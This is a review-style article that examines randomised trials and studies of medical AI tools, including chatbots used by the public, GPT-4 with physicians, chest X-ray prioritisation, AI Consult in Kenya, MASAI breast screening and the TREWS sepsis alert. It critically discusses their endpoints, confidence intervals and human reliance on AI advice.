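The largest gap between a model and its users comes from an experiment with people who had no medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

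Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

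| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

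The control group had 1.76 times the other groups' odds of naming a relevant condition. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which participants got right 43% of the time overall. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The table shows two separate losses, the first of which occurred when participants described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people limited what the model could answer by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

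The second loss came after the model replied. In at least half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than someone choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

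The models also made mistakes they might have avoided with the full scenario. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number, though the participants lived in the UK. The surgeon Gezzer Ortega, in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, calls the problem a communication gap, not a knowledge gap. That fits most of the evidence, but the advice to lie down was wrong.

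Some of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, without penalising wrong ones, so naming more conditions gave an answer a better chance of being marked correct. For the level of care, each answer had to be a single option. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average.

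Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their scores were unrelated to people's scores for naming conditions and only weakly related to people's scores for choosing care.

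The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might give a chatbot more or less detail than they did. Newer models' greater medical knowledge could not have closed much of the gap, because the models in this experiment already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model might do so with better questions and one clear recommendation, but developers can find out only by testing it with people.

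### Physicians with GPT-4

An early experiment found little benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, even though physicians should be better than the public at describing a case and judging a suggestion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use GPT-4 or only their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Both groups had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

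The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, that interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial also did not test why the physicians failed to match the model. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The researchers had also refined the model's own prompt in advance, which gave it an advantage. Its score came from only three runs of the same six cases, so its 16-point lead over physicians working without it could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points.

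The next trial tested how physicians manage patients rather than how they diagnose them. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung by chance. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be best for someone with a short life expectancy. Goh and colleagues randomised 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 and revealed each of the five cases in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as physicians who used it.

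Physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. After adjustment for length, the benefit fell to 3.7 points. The main score also did not penalize wrong answers. A separate check for harm found that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could cause severe harm. So the model seems to have improved physicians' plans a little, partly by making them more thorough, without making them noticeably safer.

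The two trials differ in too many ways to show that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) lists the task, the available information, the scoring and how physicians used the model as possible reasons for the different results.

### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model for clinicians that received a CE mark in March 2025. According to news reports in September 2026, doctors worked faster with the software but their diagnoses were no more accurate. The trial is described in a 2026 medRxiv preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the preprint.

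The researchers randomised 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each physician worked through three short cases from published reports, on Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. The physicians gave a diagnosis before and after using either the AI system Prof. Valmed or, in the control group, any resources they chose except a language model.

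| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct, before any resource | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in time was highly statistically significant, but neither difference in final accuracy was significant. But with about 120 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference in accuracy of ten percentage points in either direction.

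MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, exactly as often as the physicians who used it. The trial therefore does not support Yesil Science's interpretation that the model was capable but its ability did not carry over to doctors. With only three cases, a single disease that the software handled badly would lower its score by 33 points, so the 33.3% figure is a poor estimate of its accuracy in rheumatology as a whole.

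Saving nearly two minutes is useful if doctors would otherwise spend that time searching. But the saving applies only to the search, and a real consultation also includes talking to and examining the patient.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and what changes them

Experiments have found both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. In ALLIANCE, the researchers reported substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used Prof. Valmed, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. The control group showed the same pattern, so the overconfidence was not specific to the software. But only 36% of the software's users said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it, which may have made it harder for them to abandon wrong answers.

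Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues more often made the opposite error of leaving out a correct suggestion. One participant deliberately withheld information to test the model, while two others seem to have trusted it because it sounded human or confident. Clinicians can also under-rely on a model by ignoring its alerts, a problem investigators have studied in Kenya.

Changing the interface can improve clinicians' scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians the same cases as in the 2024 trial, with a version of GPT-4 that followed a fixed procedure. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the software then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own answers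 first. The comparison score without AI was 75%, and the model alone averaged 87%.

Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure for the improvement over the 2024 trial. It probably contributed, but more of their clinicians also used generative AI regularly (39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2024). The 75% was the second-opinion group's score before they saw the model's analysis, so some of their gain may have come from looking at the case again.

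When clinicians typed their answers first, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid this by completing the model's analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, then hiding the analysis until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

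Seeing the model's analysis first improved scores on final diagnoses and next steps by 8.9 percentage points. That makes sense for a model that does very well on these cases, but seeing a weaker model's analysis first could pass its mistakes on to clinicians. Even with this model, clinicians who used it as a second opinion scored lower on those decisions in 8% of cases after consulting it, and higher in 36%.

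There is less evidence about training. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained an estimated five points from GPT-4, and the others gained nothing. The confidence interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Frequent use is also different from training, which neither of the group's trials tested by randomising physicians to receive it. Training would need to teach physicians when to disagree with the model, since a course that only made them more trusting could lead them to accept wrong advice instead of rejecting correct advice. Regular use might also erode the skill that doctors need to catch a model's mistakes.

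People using a model can be more accurate than the model alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model itself. The students with the model took much longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the other students, possibly because they were checking its suggestions.

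### Whether the model should act alone

A hospital could remove people from the decision if they make a model's answers worse. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who used it. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a clinician to make up for rejecting some of its correct advice. If the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, a clinician who rejects a tenth of its correct advice loses eight right answers, and can make up for them by correcting eight of the 20 errors. If the model is right on 95, a clinician who rejects correct advice at the same rate loses nine or ten right answers, and correcting all five errors would not offset that loss.

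But this arithmetic covers only the clinician's judgment of a finished case description. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. The researchers also replaced the name of one distinctive skin pattern with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash, which someone in a clinic would first have to notice. Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

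Part of that objection has weakened since 2024, because Microsoft's MAI-DxO chose its own questions and tests when it outperformed generalist physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the tests it chose also had a lower estimated cost. But the simulation supplied findings on request, so nobody had to examine a patient.

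The experiment by Bean and colleagues is closer to showing how a chatbot would perform acting alone, without a doctor. The patient would still have to describe the symptoms, understand the advice and decide whether to follow it. When people supplied the information, the models' accuracy in naming conditions fell by about a quarter, before anyone had a chance to reject a suggestion.

Responsibility is a separate issue from accuracy. A doctor who approves a model's decision can answer to the patient if it goes wrong, and a hospital that removes the doctor has to decide who will. But a doctor who approves 200 results a day without time to check them takes the blame and can do little to protect patients. Goh and colleagues similarly warn in their 2025 paper that physicians may become the only safeguard against a model's false statements.

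The case for letting a model act without a clinician is strongest when the model receives everything a specialist would use, as it might with a retinal photograph, and when a mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment rather than an operation. The case is much weaker when a patient arrives with a new pain that nobody has examined. To test a model in that situation, investigators would have to start with the unexamined patient and compare the model alone, the clinician alone and the two together.

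## Randomised trials in routine care

To find out whether patients benefit from a tool, investigators have to compare ordinary care with and without it.

### What randomisation adds

The simplest comparison is between results before and after a hospital installs a tool. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish hospital service that made this comparison for software that reads chest X-rays. The average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51. But the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through appointments, so nobody could tell how much of the reduction came from the software.

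A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the tool. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. Staff also treat both groups in the same months and hospitals. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, the tool is the most likely cause.

Investigators can randomise patients, clinicians or periods of time. Randomising patients works well unless the tool also changes how clinicians treat patients in the control group. For example, a clinician whom the software reminds to check one patient for anaemia may check the next patient without a reminder. Randomising clinicians avoids most of this problem. Randomising days suits a tool that reorders a shared queue, because moving one patient's X-ray to the front pushes the others back.

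Randomising patients in groups yields less information per patient, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The investigators in a Kenyan trial assumed that 9,000 patients, spread over 100 clinicians, would provide only as much information as 6,000 patients randomised individually.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

In LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Between July 2023 and December 2024, software called qXR analysed chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. On randomly chosen weekdays, the software notified the radiology department of each X-ray it classed as abnormal, so staff could report it immediately. On the other days it sent no notification. The analysis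 covered 93,326 X-rays, and 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Urgent referral for suspected lung cancer | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan, counting all later scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
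| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Prioritisation saved 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks. Even if patients had been diagnosed a full 13 hours earlier, their wait would have been only about 1% shorter.

Patients still had to wait for a scan. English guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Hospitals did only 88 same-day scans on prioritisation days and 84 on the others. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and organise the next tests.

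The 13 hours may also overstate the effect of prioritisation. Reports typically took more than a day, so X-rays from days with and without prioritisation were probably waiting in the same queue. Flagged X-rays could have moved ahead of those from days without prioritisation and made them wait longer.

The result is more certain for CT scans than for diagnosis. Among scans done within 14 days, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 9% shorter wait to a 10% longer one, a difference of less than a day either way. For diagnosis, it runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial does not rule out a wait about a week shorter, but this is unlikely because the steps before diagnosis hardly changed.

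The CT figures also show how difficult it is to choose an endpoint, the outcome by which a trial judges a tool. The median time to a scan was longer than the median time to diagnosis, although a scan normally comes first. This happened because the investigators counted every CT scan after the X-ray, and about four-fifths of these took place more than 14 days later. They checked the records and found that the X-ray had not prompted any of these late scans.

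Looking only at early scans removes the irrelevant ones, but it also leaves out everyone who did not have an early scan. On prioritisation days, 3.4% of patients had a scan within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days. Comparing waiting times among scanned patients cannot detect such a difference. The difference may have come from chance or from a different mix of hospitals, and it did not lead to faster diagnosis. Still, the share of all patients who had a scan within 14 days would have been a better endpoint.

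LungIMPACT tested only prioritisation. Radiologists could see the software's markings on every X-ray, whichever day the hospital took it, so the trial cannot show whether the markings helped them find cancers. Woznitza and colleagues think a comparison of AI with no AI would not have shown a meaningful difference in waiting times either, but their own data leave some doubt. In 53 of the people with cancer, the software found an abnormality but the radiology report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for those whose report was also abnormal.

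Acting on more of the flags might have brought some of those diagnoses forward, but it would also have meant checking many false alarms. The software and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that number includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

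An earlier trial, radioX, showed that an X-ray department can bring diagnosis forward by weeks. The trial, reported in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), randomised half-day sessions at a London hospital. Radiographers, who normally take X-rays but can train to interpret them, wrote the reports. In some sessions they reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the other sessions they reported within 24 hours. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

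Woznitza and colleagues think that prioritisation failed in LungIMPACT because it did not make reports fast enough. But the standard sessions in radioX already had a median reporting time of one hour, so faster reports alone can hardly have saved 31 days. The same-day scans probably mattered more, since nobody had to call the patients back. If so, an AI flag may be useful only in hospitals that can offer a scan straight away, and those hospitals may not need it. A trial could separate the two effects by randomising both the flag and the offer of a same-day scan.

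The evidence from radioX is weaker than the size of its effect suggests, and the true time saved could be much less than a month. The trial took place in one hospital with three reporting radiographers, and only 49 patients had lung cancer. Waiting times overlapped widely. The middle half of patients waited 19 to 70 days with immediate reporting and 29 to 78 days without it. The investigators had planned to measure time to treatment but changed the main outcome to time to diagnosis. A neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting had the same median of 63 days, which slightly supports the result, but it had only 11 cancers.

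### AI Consult in Kenya: fewer errors in the notes

Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool for them called AI Consult. As an officer fills in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert, which appears as a pop-up, but can then ignore the advice.

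*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports Penda's first large study of AI Consult, which covered 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the main comparison began after a month in which staff got used to the tool and Penda adjusted it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

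Errors were so common that these percentages represent many visits. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call about a week later, only 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the errors in the notes cannot have made much difference to how patients felt by then.

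The panel could see only what clinicians had written down, which may have favoured the tool. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so a clinician who examined a child's chest without recording it would look worse than one the software had reminded to do so. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and employed several of the researchers. Visits also took longer for clinicians with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

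Asking patients can also give misleading results. Patients who received medicines the panel judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted. If so, a tool that prevented needless prescriptions could appear to fail because more patients went to other clinics.

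### AI Consult in Kenya: the trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. The investigators randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

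The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. None of them knew which officers had used the AI.

The physicians also rated 2,000 consultations and preferred the treatment plans of officers who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. For example, if half of the plans written without the tool met a given standard, about 63% of those written with it would. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

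These raw numbers give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of the AI.

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which helps to explain the reversal. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of who provides it, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the software. An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen.

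| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

In this example, the AI prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, but the AI group's overall result looks worse because more of its patients attended the clinic with sicker people. Differences between officers can mislead in the same way, for instance if a very busy officer in the AI group happened to see many difficult cases. The published figures do not show how much of the reversal came from clinics and how much from officers.

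The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not prove a benefit, because the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics.

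### Why rare outcomes need huge trials

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, although they attribute the trial's lack of precision partly to fewer failures than expected. The larger problem was their assumption that software could halve the failure rate. Under otherwise similar assumptions, a trial would need roughly 50,000 patients to detect a fall of a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%.

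A low failure rate also limits what any tool can achieve. About 20 of every 1,000 patients in the control group had a treatment failure, so a better plan could have prevented at most those 20 failures, and some of those patients would have done badly with any treatment. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its clinicians feedback, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker care.

Death and hospital admission, the outcomes that matter most, were rarer still, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. Chance alone could easily have turned 17 into 13 or 21, so a trial of this size could not detect even a real reduction of a quarter. Detecting one would take about 120,000 patients, before any allowance for randomising clinicians instead of patients. Two academics hired by the trial's sponsor to study the question also concluded that detecting modest differences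 would take more than 100,000. At the trial's enrolment rate, reaching 100,000 would have taken almost two and a half years, and the organisers decided not to extend it.

The trial was also too small to rule out a rare harm. Reviewers did not attribute any serious event to the AI assistance. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as safe in the abstract but acknowledge the trial's limited size later in the paper.

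### What officers did with the alerts

Officers often did not act on the tool's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the physicians judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

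This is large-scale under-reliance, and it probably reduced any benefit the tool could have had. Because nobody required officers to follow the advice or rewarded them for doing so, the trial measured the tool as people would ordinarily use it. It cannot show whether following more of the advice would have reduced treatment failure. It might not have, if much of the advice concerned details that had little effect on recovery.

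AI Consult could still be worth using if it saves money. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group. But the investigators had not planned this comparison, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### MASAI: saving work without missing more cancers

A tool that saves labour can be useful without making patients healthier, as long as they do no worse. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested such a tool. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

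*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomised in 2021 and 2022.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
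| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next is due, or within two years if the woman has no more screenings. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

MASAI was a **non-inferiority** trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Investigators choose this margin, the largest worsening they would accept, before seeing the results. The new method passes if even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is within the margin. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference, which is the usual result of a very small trial even when one method is much worse.

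The margin in MASAI was 20%, which would allow interval cancers to rise from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000 women. The observed ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. Choosing the margin means judging how much risk is worth taking to save work. If the true ratio were 1.18, AI-supported screening would lead to about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

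Interval cancers, which screening did not catch before they came to light in some other way, are a better endpoint than cancers found at screening. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, but that count does not separate dangerous tumours caught in time from those that grow too slowly ever to harm the patient. Finding the slow-growing ones leads only to needless treatment. If AI finds more of the cancers that would soon have caused symptoms, there should be fewer interval cancers.

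Sensitivity in MASAI is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is about 76 more cancers found with AI support, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the other 65 at the next screening, and some might never have caused any trouble. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many there were of each kind.

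The rise in sensitivity has the same weakness. Detecting 76 more cancers would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78% even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This counts against the idea that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

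Lund University announced that there were "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" with AI. The count is correct, but the statement overstates what the trial established. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and if the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time. The university also reported 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes, based on 43 cases with AI and 59 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

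MASAI still gives screening programmes with too few radiologists good reason to use AI in this way. The radiologists had much less to read, false alarms did not increase, and a large rise in interval cancers is unlikely. The case is weaker where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to save. The results also do not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, and finding out would take many more years.

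### How often trials succeed

Most randomised trials of medical AI report success. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials involving the heart and circulation, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine more broadly. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier reviews, by Lam and colleagues and by Han and colleagues.

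| Review | Randomised trials | Reported a positive main result | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 71% | 23% |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 74% | 30% |
| Lam and colleagues | 39 | 77% | 21% |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% | Not given in the summary |

The main results were often not about patients' health. In the review by Han and colleagues, 54% of trials measured diagnostic performance as their main endpoint. In the review by Ong and colleagues, most positive results concerned steps of care, such as procedure time. All six trials that measured procedure time as their main outcome found that AI reduced it.

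Only three of the 31 cardiovascular trials had death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as their main endpoint, and all three reported a benefit. In a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, AI read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The rate of death over 90 days was 17% lower in the AI group (confidence interval 1% to 30% lower). In a trial of 21,603 stroke patients in China, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths was 26% lower with decision support. In the third trial, with 357 patients, an irregular heartbeat returned less often after AI-guided treatment. These results show that AI can improve patient outcomes, but three trials are too few to say how often it does.

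More patients do not always provide better evidence. The review by Ong and colleagues included 1.69 million patients, but 1.55 million of them came from one British trial of AI stethoscopes. Clinics that received the stethoscopes did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than clinics that did not. When the reviewers pooled three trials of AI that supports decisions using medical images, serious cardiovascular events were 26% less common with AI. But the result was no longer statistically significant when any one of the three trials was left out, and the reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty.

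Bias is a serious concern because clinicians usually know whether they have access to the AI, which can affect how they treat patients or record results. Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed 54 trials and rated 16 at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk. One of the most impressive results, a 38% reduction in the odds of death among patients with pneumonia, came from a trial they rated at high risk of bias. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* found some concerns about bias in all six randomised trials it covered.

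Many trials are also too small or do not justify their size. Zah and colleagues examined 84 clinical trials of AI-based digital health tools, including some trials without a control group. In 39% of the 84 trials, the investigators had not calculated how many patients they needed.

In several of the unsuccessful trials, as in the Kenyan one, good advice had little effect because people did not act on it. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a Danish trial of software that analysed emergency calls and detected cardiac arrest with a sensitivity of 85%. Dispatchers often disregarded its alerts. They recognised 93.7% of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a US trial, software found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records, but clinicians accepted only 22% of its alerts and later measures of care did not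 improve significantly.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but finds much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. The percentage of positive trials doesn't show this difference because it gives every endpoint the same weight. For example, a trial in which AI helped 37 health professionals capture an ultrasound image 28 seconds faster counts as much as the Taiwanese trial in which fewer patients died.

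## Evidence from tools already in use

Hospitals adopt most AI tools without a randomised trial, so their records are often the only evidence of how patients fare when the tools are used. These records can cover many more patients than a trial and may reveal rare failures. But hospitals do not randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool, so it is hard to tell which outcomes the tool caused.

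### TREWS: prompt and late responses to a sepsis alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to develop TREWS, a sepsis warning system. When it raises an alert, a clinician assesses the patient and can confirm that sepsis is likely. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues published a study of its use at five hospitals.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, restates the main result for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients whose alerts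 were confirmed within three hours.

Mirugwe calls this study a trial, but the investigators did not decide which alerts would get a prompt response. That depended on the clinicians and on how busy they were. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose alerts waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their survival with or without an alert. In this invented example, a prompt response makes no difference to anyone's survival:

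| Deaths | Alert confirmed within three hours | Alert not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Overstretched shifts | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All shifts | 176 of 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 of 800 (18.0%) |

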